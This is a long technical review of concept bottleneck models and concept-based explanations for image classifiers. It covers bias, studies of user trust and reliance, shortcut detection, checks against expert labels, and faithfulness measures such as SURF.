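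CLIP never trained on these pictures, so Tong and colleagues attribute its 7.12% to bias already in the model. Some of it could be stereotype, and some could come from real differences between the pictures, which the measure can't separate from stereotype. For example, the men in a "painting" category might mostly paint walls while the women mostly paint canvases.

A standard CBM reduces bias amplification by only half a point and lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. To look for proxies for gender, the researchers trained a model to predict gender from the same concepts. The strongest predictors included "a necktie" and "a surgeon" for men, and "a blouse" and "a nurse" for women. They also included "clay" for men and "a goal" for women, which have no obvious connection to gender.

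Removing the biased concepts and retraining did not improve fairness. Tong and colleagues suspect that the new weights picked up gender from the remaining concepts through leakage. Setting the biased concepts to zero without retraining lowered bias amplification by only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

An auditor who looks only at the largest contributions can overlook a lot. For one picture of someone frying food, the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. With only the top 25 concepts, the model changed its answer to "cooking".

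Two other changes worked better. The first keeps only the highest concept scores for each picture and sets the rest to zero, which limits leakage and needs no gender labels. The second, adversarial debiasing, trains another network to predict gender from the model's output, and trains the model to answer correctly while making gender hard to predict. Together they reduced bias amplification to 6.29%, which is 28% less than in the network without concepts, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. With the same debiasing, the network without concepts reached only 7.21%, at almost the same accuracy. In this experiment, concepts did reduce bias once the researchers had limited leakage.

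The improvement reduces readability. With 30 concepts per picture, accuracy was 37.5%, so the more accurate versions in the table must use considerably more concepts, and few people would read them all. Tong and colleagues expect the filter to help with other protected attributes too, because it doesn't target gender. ImSitu has no labels for race or age, so they could measure the benefit only for gender.

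## How concept explanations affect users' trust and decisions

Developers offer concept explanations partly so that people can judge when to accept a model's answer. This works better when users can see that a concept is wrong. If an explanation lists "striped chest" for a bird with a plain chest, anyone can spot the mistake. But "ulcerated" looks right on an ulcerated lesion, even if the detector responded only to the crust on top.

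### Trust, reliance and justified reliance

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often people give the same answer as the model. Neither measure shows whether reliance is justified, meaning that people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

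Suppose a task has two possible answers and the model is right 80% of the time. Let *a* be the share of its right answers that a person follows, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Then

the person's accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*.

Someone who copies every answer from the model follows all the right ones (*a* = 1), rejects none of the wrong ones (*b* = 0), and is 80% accurate. Someone who follows 90% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones is 84% accurate, although they agree with the model only 80% of the time.

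Agreement with a model also overstates reliance on it. If the model is right on 80% of items, a person who ignores it and is right on 73% of items, whether or not the model is right, will still agree with it on about 64% of items (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27).

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested CBMs as decision aids in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. One group worked alone, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third saw the answer and six concepts, each marked as detected or not. A fourth group saw the same display as the third and could switch concepts on and off to see whether the answer changed.

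Each participant judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. The researchers warned them that the system could make mistakes but never told them whether an answer was right.

| Support | Accuracy on emails (%) | Accuracy on sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts, view only | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts, changeable | 83 | 83 |

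Copying the model would have given 80%, so people who saw concepts did only slightly better than the model alone. They did significantly better than people without support, but they did not do significantly better overall in either study than people who saw only the model's answer.

Concepts helped most with the emails the model got wrong. People who could view the concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This result is fragile, because its p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The group that could change the concepts saw the same information, but its advantage over the answer-only group was smaller and not significant. People without support did about as well on these emails as people who viewed concepts. Perhaps seeing only the answer misled people, and viewing the concepts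 counteracted this.

The results were different for sparrows. People who viewed concepts followed 90% of the model's right answers, and people who saw only the answer followed 85%. With these figures and the overall accuracies, the formula gives a *b* of about 50% with concepts and 55% without, give or take four or five points for rounding. People working alone were right on roughly 70% of the same birds. None of the differences on wrong answers was significant, and they give no sign that viewing concepts protected people from the model's mistakes. Participants may have found it harder to overrule the model on an unfamiliar bird than on an email.

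The comparison with unsupported participants is also less reliable in the sparrow study. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of its 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed were in the unsupported group. The participants left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it is.

The sparrow study also contains an unplanned example of misleading concept names. According to the supplement, the researchers renamed several CUB attributes to make them easier to understand. They changed "brown crown" to "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft of feathers, and replaced a label for the colour of the nape with one for the eyebrow. But the detectors had been trained on the original labels, so a participant who looked for a tuft was checking the detector against a property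 it had not been trained to find.

### Who changes the concepts

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Across the whole group, participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones (33% versus 5% for sparrows, and 22% versus 9% for emails). But they left most wrong concepts unchanged, although the instructions asked them to correct any they disagreed with.

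With sparrows, people were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. With emails, they were right on 82% where they changed a concept and 83% of the others. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed anything, accuracy in the sparrow group that could change concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). They conclude that people need to interact with the model to get its full benefit.

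People who use the controls may be more careful, and the researchers removed the less active participants from only one group. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection can't be the whole explanation, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Their own tables weaken this reply. After the exclusion, the odds of a right answer relative to people without support rose from 1.98 to 2.69 with sparrows, but they also rose from 1.65 to 2.04 with emails, a pattern that self-selection could produce. A fairer test would require a randomly chosen group to check every concept.

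Overall trust, measured with an eight-item questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the three groups with support in either study. People who had changed concepts stood out on only one item, agreeing less than the answer-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. This difference appeared in both studies, so it may be real, but the comparison has the same self-selection problem.

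### When a wrong concept discredits a right answer

A user who sees an obvious mistake in the explanation may reject the model's answer even when the answer is right. Bogani and colleagues looked for this in an exploratory analysis. Two of them marked by hand which concepts were present in each item. The two agreed on 90% of their initial judgements for birds but only 74% for emails, so the team used only the birds. For photographs whose species the model had identified correctly, the team checked whether people followed the model's answer less often when more of the displayed concepts were wrong.

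Among people who could only view the concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of following the right answer by 0.72. If someone would otherwise follow 90% of right answers, one error would lower this to about 87%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 1.59 (74% to 93% in this example), so the data are compatible with no effect or even a small benefit.

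For people who could change the concepts, the corresponding figure was 1.21, also with a wide interval. Only the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042). Bogani and colleagues suggest that being able to correct a concept may keep people from rejecting a right answer. That is plausible, since someone who fixes "striped chest" and gets the same species again learns that the mistake didn't change the prediction. But no photograph had more than two concept errors, and the researchers say the analysis was probably too small to detect such effects reliably.

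### Dermatology clinicians and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a CBM with 12 clinicians who had expertise in dermatology. Each clinician diagnosed the same ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model scored 22 concepts from SkinCon, and clinicians could adjust each score with a slider. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps. The model was right on seven of the ten photographs.

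Furby and colleagues report that clinicians who made no interventions agreed with the model about 81% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy, while those who intervened agreed with its original answer 66% of the time. They infer that the first group trusted the model too much and that intervening helped the second group trust it about the right amount.

The figures do not firmly support this. They are consistent with clinicians agreeing with the model in 72 of 88 cases without an intervention and 21 of 32 cases with one, so they compare cases rather than clinicians. Seven clinicians intervened at some point, but not on every photograph, and they may have done so mostly where the model looked wrong. If the model was right in 65 of the 88 cases without an intervention and 19 of the 32 with one, its overall accuracy would still be 70%, but agreement would exceed accuracy by similar amounts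 in the two groups, eight and six percentage points.

The totals allow a rough estimate of justified reliance. Over 120 diagnoses, the model was right 84 times and the clinicians 94 times, and they disagreed in 27 cases. With only two possible diagnoses, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. Both were therefore right in about

(84 + 94 − 27) / 2 = 75.5 cases.

The half case means one of the published figures must be slightly off, but the overall pattern is clear. The clinicians' diagnoses matched about 90% of the model's right answers and half of its wrong ones. Their agreement with the wrong answers could be overtrust, or the photographs the model misclassified could also be hard for clinicians. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no group working without the model's support. The clinicians said they gave the model little weight.

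Interventions did not clearly improve diagnosis. Clinicians who intervened at least once were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who never did. Only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the model's answer. The corrections generally made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts improves a model's accuracy, but their corrections came from the dataset's labels. Furby and colleagues suspect that clinicians and the model weigh concepts differently. Another possible reason is that the concept scores contain extra information, which a correction can erase.

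Furby and colleagues asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The eight groups of 13 differed in the explanations they were given and in whether their model was 99% or 81% accurate in testing. With the more accurate model, people who saw concepts chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. The combined improvement was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but letting people change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

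Players who intervened agreed with the model's original suggestion 77% of the time and with its final one 83%. Furby and colleagues treat such increases as a sign of greater trust. But a player who wants to stand can move the sliders until the model also recommends standing. Agreement then rises because the player has changed the model's recommendation, so the increase is not evidence of greater trust.

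### How many concepts people will read

Bogani and colleagues limited their model to six concepts to avoid overloading participants. According to Furby and colleagues, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts. People may use far fewer when they make a decision, but most of the concept lists that developers use for birds are longer than even 32.

Shortening the display by hiding the smaller contributions can leave out much of what determined the answer, as with the picture of someone frying food. If developers shorten the model's own list of concepts instead, leakage tends to increase. The people in the sparrow study had an unusually easy task because they had six concepts to read, all visible in every photograph, and a task predictor that identified every test bird correctly when given the dataset's concept labels. Results from such a system may not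 carry over to one with hundreds of concepts and leaky scores.

Any list short enough to read is also unlikely to include a shortcut that nobody expected.

### Can concepts reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Suppose a hospital's X-ray model relies on a tag that one clinic prints on its images. An engineer who suspects the tag can collect tagged images, train a CAV for "tag" and test whether it affects the model's predictions. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where the engineer does not suspect the tag.

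The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, after adding a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To check whether a model had learned to use this mark as a shortcut, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the model switched its answer to the marked class. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every mark and class.

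A radiologist marked concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints in the hand X-rays, which the models sorted by age group. When the researchers tested a concept for the spurious signal itself, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, the scores from faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an engineer looking at them would have had little reason to suspect the tag.

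Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
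|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who were given TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model; their median rating was 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for users who don't know what to look for.

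Uninformed people with TCAV gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The explanation seems to have made them less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. In practice, a lukewarm recommendation might still lead people to use the model. It might also prompt someone to investigate further, which the experiment didn't test.

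### Information that people can't read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They asked whether explanations contain any information about an unknown shortcut, even if people cannot see it. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested the classifier on explanations from models it had not seen. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would score 0.5.

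Researchers tested three planted marks on two sets of computer-generated shapes. Saliency maps scored between 0.72 and 1.00, and influential training pictures scored between 0.68 and 0.89. A method that extracts concepts from a network's activations scored between 0.57 and 0.74, the lowest of the three in five of the six tests. Its explanations contained some information about the shortcut even when the mark was absent, though accuracy was only 0.53 to 0.65.

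These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, despite the papers' opposing titles. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't perceive the information in explanations, and they tested no users. They also trained their classifier on labelled explanations from 70 faulty and 70 normal models, and every faulty model had the shortcut that the classifier was later tested on. An engineer wouldn't have this help, because anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know the shortcut. The reply does show that the failure lies partly in how explanations present information, so better tools might extract more from them.

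Concept explanations probably do worst because they discard so much information. A saliency map has a value for every pixel, but a list of concepts has only a few numbers for properties that somebody chose in advance.

### Finding a shortcut that is on the list

The method of Abid and colleagues, which looks for concepts that would correct a misclassified picture, works well if the list does contain the shortcut. If *z* is the picture's list of activations, *v*ᵢ the CAV of concept *i*, scaled to the largest amount of the concept seen in the data, and *t* the part of the network that turns activations into an answer, the method searches for weights *w*ᵢ that minimise

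error of *t*(*z* + Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ) + a penalty on the size of the weights.

The penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. Limits on the weights also stop the method from adding a concept that the picture already shows.

Abid and colleagues trained 20 animal classifiers, each with a planted shortcut. For example, one classifier's training images showed dogs only in snow, and it then misclassified dogs elsewhere. On average, the planted concept was among the three concepts their explanation method ranked highest for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% for models without the shortcut. The lowest rate for any model with a shortcut was 70%, for dogs on grass.

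Abid and colleagues also removed the planted concept from the list of 168. For dogs on beds, the top suggestions became "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", from which most people could guess "bed". For dogs in snow, they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", which make "snow" much harder to guess. The researchers consider such hints reasonably informative, but they ran no user study, so nobody knows how often people would interpret them correctly.

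Abid and colleagues tested their method on real photographs, using a classifier for 114 skin conditions. The classifier's training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 pictures of the lightest skin and 24 of dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified pictures of this condition on dark skin, the method listed "dark skin" among the three concepts whose removal would most help the classifier answer correctly. It also sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan" for skin pictures. Abid and colleagues expect users to discard such suggestions easily, but users who discard concepts that seem irrelevant may also discard a real shortcut they did not expect, such as a clinic's tag.

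The method also works only when there are mistakes to explain. Someone whose test pictures all show dogs in snow will see few errors and have no reason to run it. As with the boats ashore, the test data has to include exceptions, such as dogs without snow.

### Overtrust and undue rejection

The studies of emails, sparrows and skin photographs concern concept errors that people could see if they looked. For such errors, there is weak evidence that concept explanations help people reject a model's wrong answers, and weaker evidence that the explanations lead people to reject right ones.

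A visible concept error is a reason to doubt a model's answer if the answer really follows from the named concepts, but the answer may still be right if the concept scores carry other information. For example, the model that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on CLIP's labels almost always identified the object correctly despite its poor concepts. Its explanations would contain many visible mistakes, and a user who rejected an answer because of them would nearly always be rejecting a correct one.

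Users will probably trust an explanation too much when its concepts have hidden errors, because they see no reason to doubt the explanation or correct the concepts. This is a reasonable inference, but none of these user studies tested it directly. They didn't give people a concept that seemed correct but relied on a spurious correlation, then measure what they did. The closest evidence is the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who planted the shortcut in the classifier being explained, not in a concept detector.

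The same faulty detector can also produce both kinds of error. If the "ulcer" detector actually responds to crust, its explanation looks right on every crusted ulcer and wrong on a crust without an ulcer. Doctors at a clinic that treats mostly crusted ulcers would see many explanations that look right before the first visible mistake, which they might then assume is rare.

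## Checking and correcting concepts against expert expectations

To find out whether an "ulcer" detector responds to crust, a team has to seek out patients with crust but no ulcer, or an ulcer but no crust, before anyone relies on the detector. The team needs people who know what "ulcer" means, but the basic test doesn't require seeing inside the network.

### Errors in four combinations

For each concept, the team first lists what should change the detector's answer and what shouldn't. For "ulcer", a break in the skin should change the answer, but crust, lighting, skin colour and the final diagnosis shouldn't. The second list should also include incidental objects in the images. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a standard melanoma dataset has colourful plasters near benign lesions and rulers or skin markers beside malignant ones. In a set of chest X-rays, pacemakers are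 more common in patients with enlarged hearts.

Experts will overlook some of the things that often appear with a concept, and software can suggest others. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) sorts each class's training pictures into clusters and measures how much a candidate's link with the class varies between them. A bed may be evidence for "cat" in indoor pictures but not in outdoor ones, while the shape of a cat is evidence in both, so the method flags the bed as suspect. But if every cat in the collection is on a bed, the data cannot be used to separate the two.

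*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* looks for companions in a classifier's weights. Each class's weights start as the VLM's vector for the class name and change during training. If *w*ₖ are the trained weights of class *k* and *m* is the vector of an unrelated phrase, the phrase's score is

*w*ₖ·*m* − the smallest value of *w*ⱼ·*m* for any class *j*,

which is high if training has moved this class towards the phrase and left some other class far from it. This method linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl, and the classifier recognised all of them. When they added firemen, it called 93.4% of the pictures fire trucks. Both methods were designed for class labels, though a concept label could take the class's place, and both can suggest only companions on their list of candidates.

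The team then collects pictures of all four combinations of the concept and a companion, and counts the errors in each. These results are invented:

| | Crust | No crust |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 2 of 100 wrong | 18 of 30 wrong |
| No ulcer | 21 of 30 wrong | 3 of 100 wrong |

The detector is wrong on 2.5% of the usual combinations of ulcer and crust and 65% of the exceptions, so it relies heavily on crust. Heidemann and colleagues' split, which puts both kinds of exception in one group, would show this too. Separating the two kinds also shows how the detector uses crust. A detector that accepts either broken skin or crust misclassifies crusts without ulcers, while one that requires both misses ulcers without crusts. If errors are common in all four combinations, the detector is poor overall.

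A single average of the four cells would be misleading, because the detector's overall error rate depends on the mix of patients. If 5% of a clinic's patients are exceptions, split evenly between the two kinds, the detector is wrong on 0.95 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 65% = 5.6% of patients. If 40% are exceptions, it is wrong on 27.5%.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the detector makes no errors on 30 crusts without ulcers. If its true error rate on such cases is *p*, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

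(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A perfect result on 30 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as about 10%. With one error in 30, the limit is about 15%. For *n* cases without an error, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 error-free cases, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

This limit applies to one cell. A team that wants to be 95% sure about all four cells at once can cautiously replace 0.05 with 0.0125, which raises the limit for 30 error-free cases to 13.6%. The cases also have to be independent, so 30 photographs of ten patients provide less evidence than photographs of 30 patients. To check whether the detector works equally well on every skin tone, the team needs all four cells for each tone.

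Exceptions can be hard to find. Among the 290 carcinomas that Boostani and colleagues examined, we can be sure of only 22 with a crust and no ulcer. Generating images is one way to get more. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that alters images, has a teacher check whether the evidence for the class is still there, and uses the results to fill rare combinations. This is more useful for training than for testing, because a generator that has seen few crusts without ulcers may draw them badly, and a detector's errors on bad images are weak evidence of how it would perform on patients.

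### Errors and disagreements in expert labels

Wrong labels also collect in the exceptional cells. Suppose a collection has 500 crusted ulcers and five crusts without an ulcer, and the labeller misses 2% of ulcers. Ten crusted ulcers then end up in the cell for crusts without ulcers, where they outnumber the five genuine cases. A perfect detector would appear to be wrong on most of that cell. A second expert should therefore label every exception without seeing the first label or the detector's score.

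Agreement between experts can look better than it is when a concept is rare. Suppose two dermatologists label 100 photographs. Both mark an ulcer in four, each marks one alone in another three, and neither marks the remaining 90. They agree on 94%, but on only four of the ten photographs where at least one of them saw an ulcer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

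κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Each dermatologist marks 7% of the photographs, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, and κ is about 0.54. The 94% agreement on SkinCon's labels may also be high partly by chance if it counts absent terms as agreements, since most of the 48 terms are absent from any one picture.

A written definition can settle some disagreements, such as whether a shallow erosion counts as an ulcer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system whose concepts come from a written list of the visible characteristics of melanomas and moles. Dermatologists annotated the training images for these, and the system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma characteristics. The diagnostic rule is explicit, but a network still determines when each characteristic is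 present.

A crust can hide an ulcer, so some photographs don't show whether one is present, however the concept is defined. A dermatologist who assumes there is an ulcer under every crust is using the same shortcut as the detector. Experts therefore need a "can't tell" option, and for some cases the true label has to come from examining the patient. The team can then measure errors on cases where the experts agree and check separately that the detector gives disputed cases intermediate scores.

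CUB's labels fail this standard because they apply to whole species, so a detector that correctly finds no visible tail in an image can be marked wrong. The labels also often make the test of four combinations impossible. They separate two attributes only if some species has one without the other, and then every bird with that combination also has its species' other features. These limits affect how to interpret the evidence for newer checks and corrections, much of which comes from CUB.

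### Swapping detectors and task predictors

A detector and a task predictor that train together can develop a private code. For example, the detector might signal red squares by a high score for "small", and the predictor would learn to read it that way. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for this by training several CBMs independently and exchanging their parts. If *g*ₐ and *h*ₐ are the detector and predictor of one model and *g*ᵦ is the detector of another, the swap drop is

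accuracy of *h*ₐ(*g*ₐ(*x*)) − accuracy of *h*ₐ(*g*ᵦ(*x*)).

If the concept scores mean the same in both models, the drop should be close to zero.

They generated pictures of single shapes with ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position, and trained CBMs to sort them into five classes. λ is the weight on the concept labels, as in Koh and colleagues' joint training.

| λ | Training | Accuracy, own detector (%) | Accuracy, swapped detector (%) | Agreement with concept labels (%) |
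|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | Standard | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.1 | Five predictors | 100.0 | 48.6 | 62.3 |
| 0.1 | Five predictors and a penalty | 100.0 | 50.5 | 62.3 |
| 0.01 | Standard | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With little weight on the concept labels, the models still classify almost perfectly, but with a swapped detector they barely beat the 20% expected from guessing. The "five predictors" method is meant to prevent private codes. It trains one detector with five task predictors, each of which loses a random fifth of the concept scores at every step. The extra penalty discourages the predictors from relying on concepts that the detector scores unreliably. At λ = 0.1, these changes nearly double the accuracy with a swapped detector, but the models still fail half the time, so they still have private codes. Raising λ to 1 eliminated the problem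 in this task.

On CUB with λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection there is mostly reliable. The result rules out private codes but not a shortcut that all the detectors share. Detectors that recognise the species and reproduce its list of attributes would be just as easy to swap, and so would two ulcer detectors that both respond to crust. The researchers point out that if wings always appear against a blue background, a detector may use the background even when it is trained on concept labels. The test would be more demanding if each detector were trained on data from a different hospital, since a shortcut that works at one hospital may fail at another.

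Disagreements between independently trained detectors also flag pictures that an expert should look at. On a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model chose the wrong species. Comparing the scores requires no concept labels for the new picture, but agreement between detectors does not prove that they are right.

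### Prototypes that show what a detector matches

If a detector's definition of "ulcer" were a set of pictures, a dermatologist could look through them. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build such a detector. It cuts an image into parts and compares each part with a set of learned example pictures, called prototypes. Every prototype has its own list of concepts, and the part takes over the concepts of the prototype it most resembles. If only two prototypes are listed as red, then

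"red" is present ⇔ some part looks like prototype 1 or some part looks like prototype 2.

Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest real image part so that people can recognise it. It also recomputes the prototype's internal vector from that image part, so the vector can't contain information that the image part lacks.

A user who finds a wrong entry can delete the prototype or correct its list, which changes the detector for all future images. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues added errors to the concept labels for pictures of coloured digits, which left some prototypes with the wrong digit in their lists. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their lists raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Accuracy was close to that of a standard CBM on digits and birds, but concept accuracy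 was about three points lower on CelebA.

An error in a digit's label is easy to see. A prototype of a crusted ulcer labeled "ulcer" would look correct, but a network still determines which images resemble it and might match them by their crusts. The dermatologist would have to check which images the network matches to the prototype, which again means looking for crusts without ulcers. The method guarantees that pixels outside the selected parts don't influence the prediction made from those parts, but for CUB the researchers used the whole photograph as a single part, so no pixels were excluded. Adding prototypes makes the detector more accurate but gives the user more to read.

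### Physicians' audits with generated images

The test of four combinations covers only the companions on the team's list. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, audited five classifiers with a method that can reveal others. A generative model altered skin images to produce counterfactuals, versions of the same picture that the classifier judges differently, and dermatologists examined the changes. According to the summary in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), the classifiers used pigmentation patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the picture's colour balance. A fixed list of medical concepts would probably not have included colour balance.

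These classifiers predicted diagnoses, but the same procedure would also work for a concept detector. The generator would alter photographs until the detector's "ulcer" score fell, and dermatologists would note whether the altered photographs showed healed skin or had only lost the crust.

If the skin heals and the crust also disappears, it isn't clear which change lowered the score. The generator may have removed the crust only because healed skin in its training images has none. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that a change can come from the classifier, from what the generator has learned about normal images, or from the search procedure. Its method uses no generator and builds the altered image from the regions that determine the classifier's output. The result may look less realistic, but realism matters less for an audit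 than whether the classifier classifies the image as intended.

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), specialists judged whether counterfactual retinal scans, which had been altered, looked realistic. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports that its counterfactuals also shifted the predictions of independent tissue-image classifiers in the intended direction. Neither test shows that the audited model used the visible change, since a realistic image can change several things at once and other classifiers can rely on the same shortcut. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* provides a better test by applying the audit to classifiers trained to detect one known concept, which the audit should identify, and to a classifier trained on shuffled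 labels, for which it should find nothing. An audit team could run the same test with its own generator before trusting any finding about an unknown model.

### Fidelity to the explained model

A concept can pass every check against expert labels and still play no part in the model it is supposed to explain. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, measure this other kind of faithfulness. They study methods that find concepts in a trained network without labels and give each one an importance for each class. Their measure, SURF, rebuilds the model's output from the explanation by simple addition:

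reconstructed score for a class = Σ (importance of concept × amount of concept in the image).

It then compares the result with the model's real output for every class, in raw scores and in probabilities. The error in probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

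A check of the SURF measure compared a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the network's last layer, with one that had random importances and one that was entirely random. SURF's probability errors were 0, 0.862 and 0.883, respectively. An older measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it ignores importances. Another measure reproduced the model's top answer for 97.6% of images when given random concepts but only 9.0% when given perfect ones, because it trains an extra network to make up for whatever the explanation lacks.

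By this standard, none of the seven explanation methods tested was faithful on object photographs with five concepts per class. The lowest probability error was 0.195. One method reproduced the model's top answer 99.4% of the time but had an error of 0.426, so it misrepresented how the model rated the other classes. SURF applies only to a network's final layer.

SURF requires no expert labels and can't detect a wrong name, such as "ulcer" for a concept that responds to crust. Anyone explaining an existing network therefore needs both this kind of check and one that uses expert labels.

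### Spreading a few expert labels

When a concept fails a check, the most direct remedy is better labels, and *Concepts Worth Having* tests how far a few can go. Its method, VH-CBM, starts from a VLM's vectors, or embeddings, which tend to place similar images close together. Experts label a small number of images, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating values between known points, spreads the labels to the rest. The influence of a labelled image *z*′ on a new image *z* is proportional to

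exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖² / 2ρ²),

where ρ is a distance learned from the data. At a distance of ρ the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. Far from any labelled image, the estimate returns to an average and the method reports high uncertainty, which it also uses to choose the concepts it asks about next.

The table compares VH-CBM after 340 labelled images with LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores and no expert labels. VH-CBM also uses CLIP here. The gain is the difference in F1, in percentage points, per 100 labelled images.

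| Data | Concept AUROC, LaBo → VH-CBM | Concept F1, LaBo → VH-CBM | Gain per 100 images | Concept F1, CBM with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 10.3 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.66 → 0.82 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 → 0.88 | 0.42 → 0.67 | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.56 → 0.82 | 7.6 | 0.86 |

Debole and colleagues had earlier reported values between 0.25 and 0.38 for LaBo on three of these datasets. The new AUROCs suggest that those values weren't ordinary AUROCs.

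Each Shapes3D image needs five answers, for the colours of the floor, wall and object and for the object's size and shape, so labelling 340 images requires at most 1,700 answers. On CUB, 340 images could require 38,080 answers, at 112 per image. The gain per 1,000 answers is then about 21 points on Shapes3D and 0.7 on CUB, or more if the method skipped concepts it was already sure about. The early labels help most. With less than 1% of CUB's training labels, concept F1 was already about 32% better than with CLIP's scores alone.

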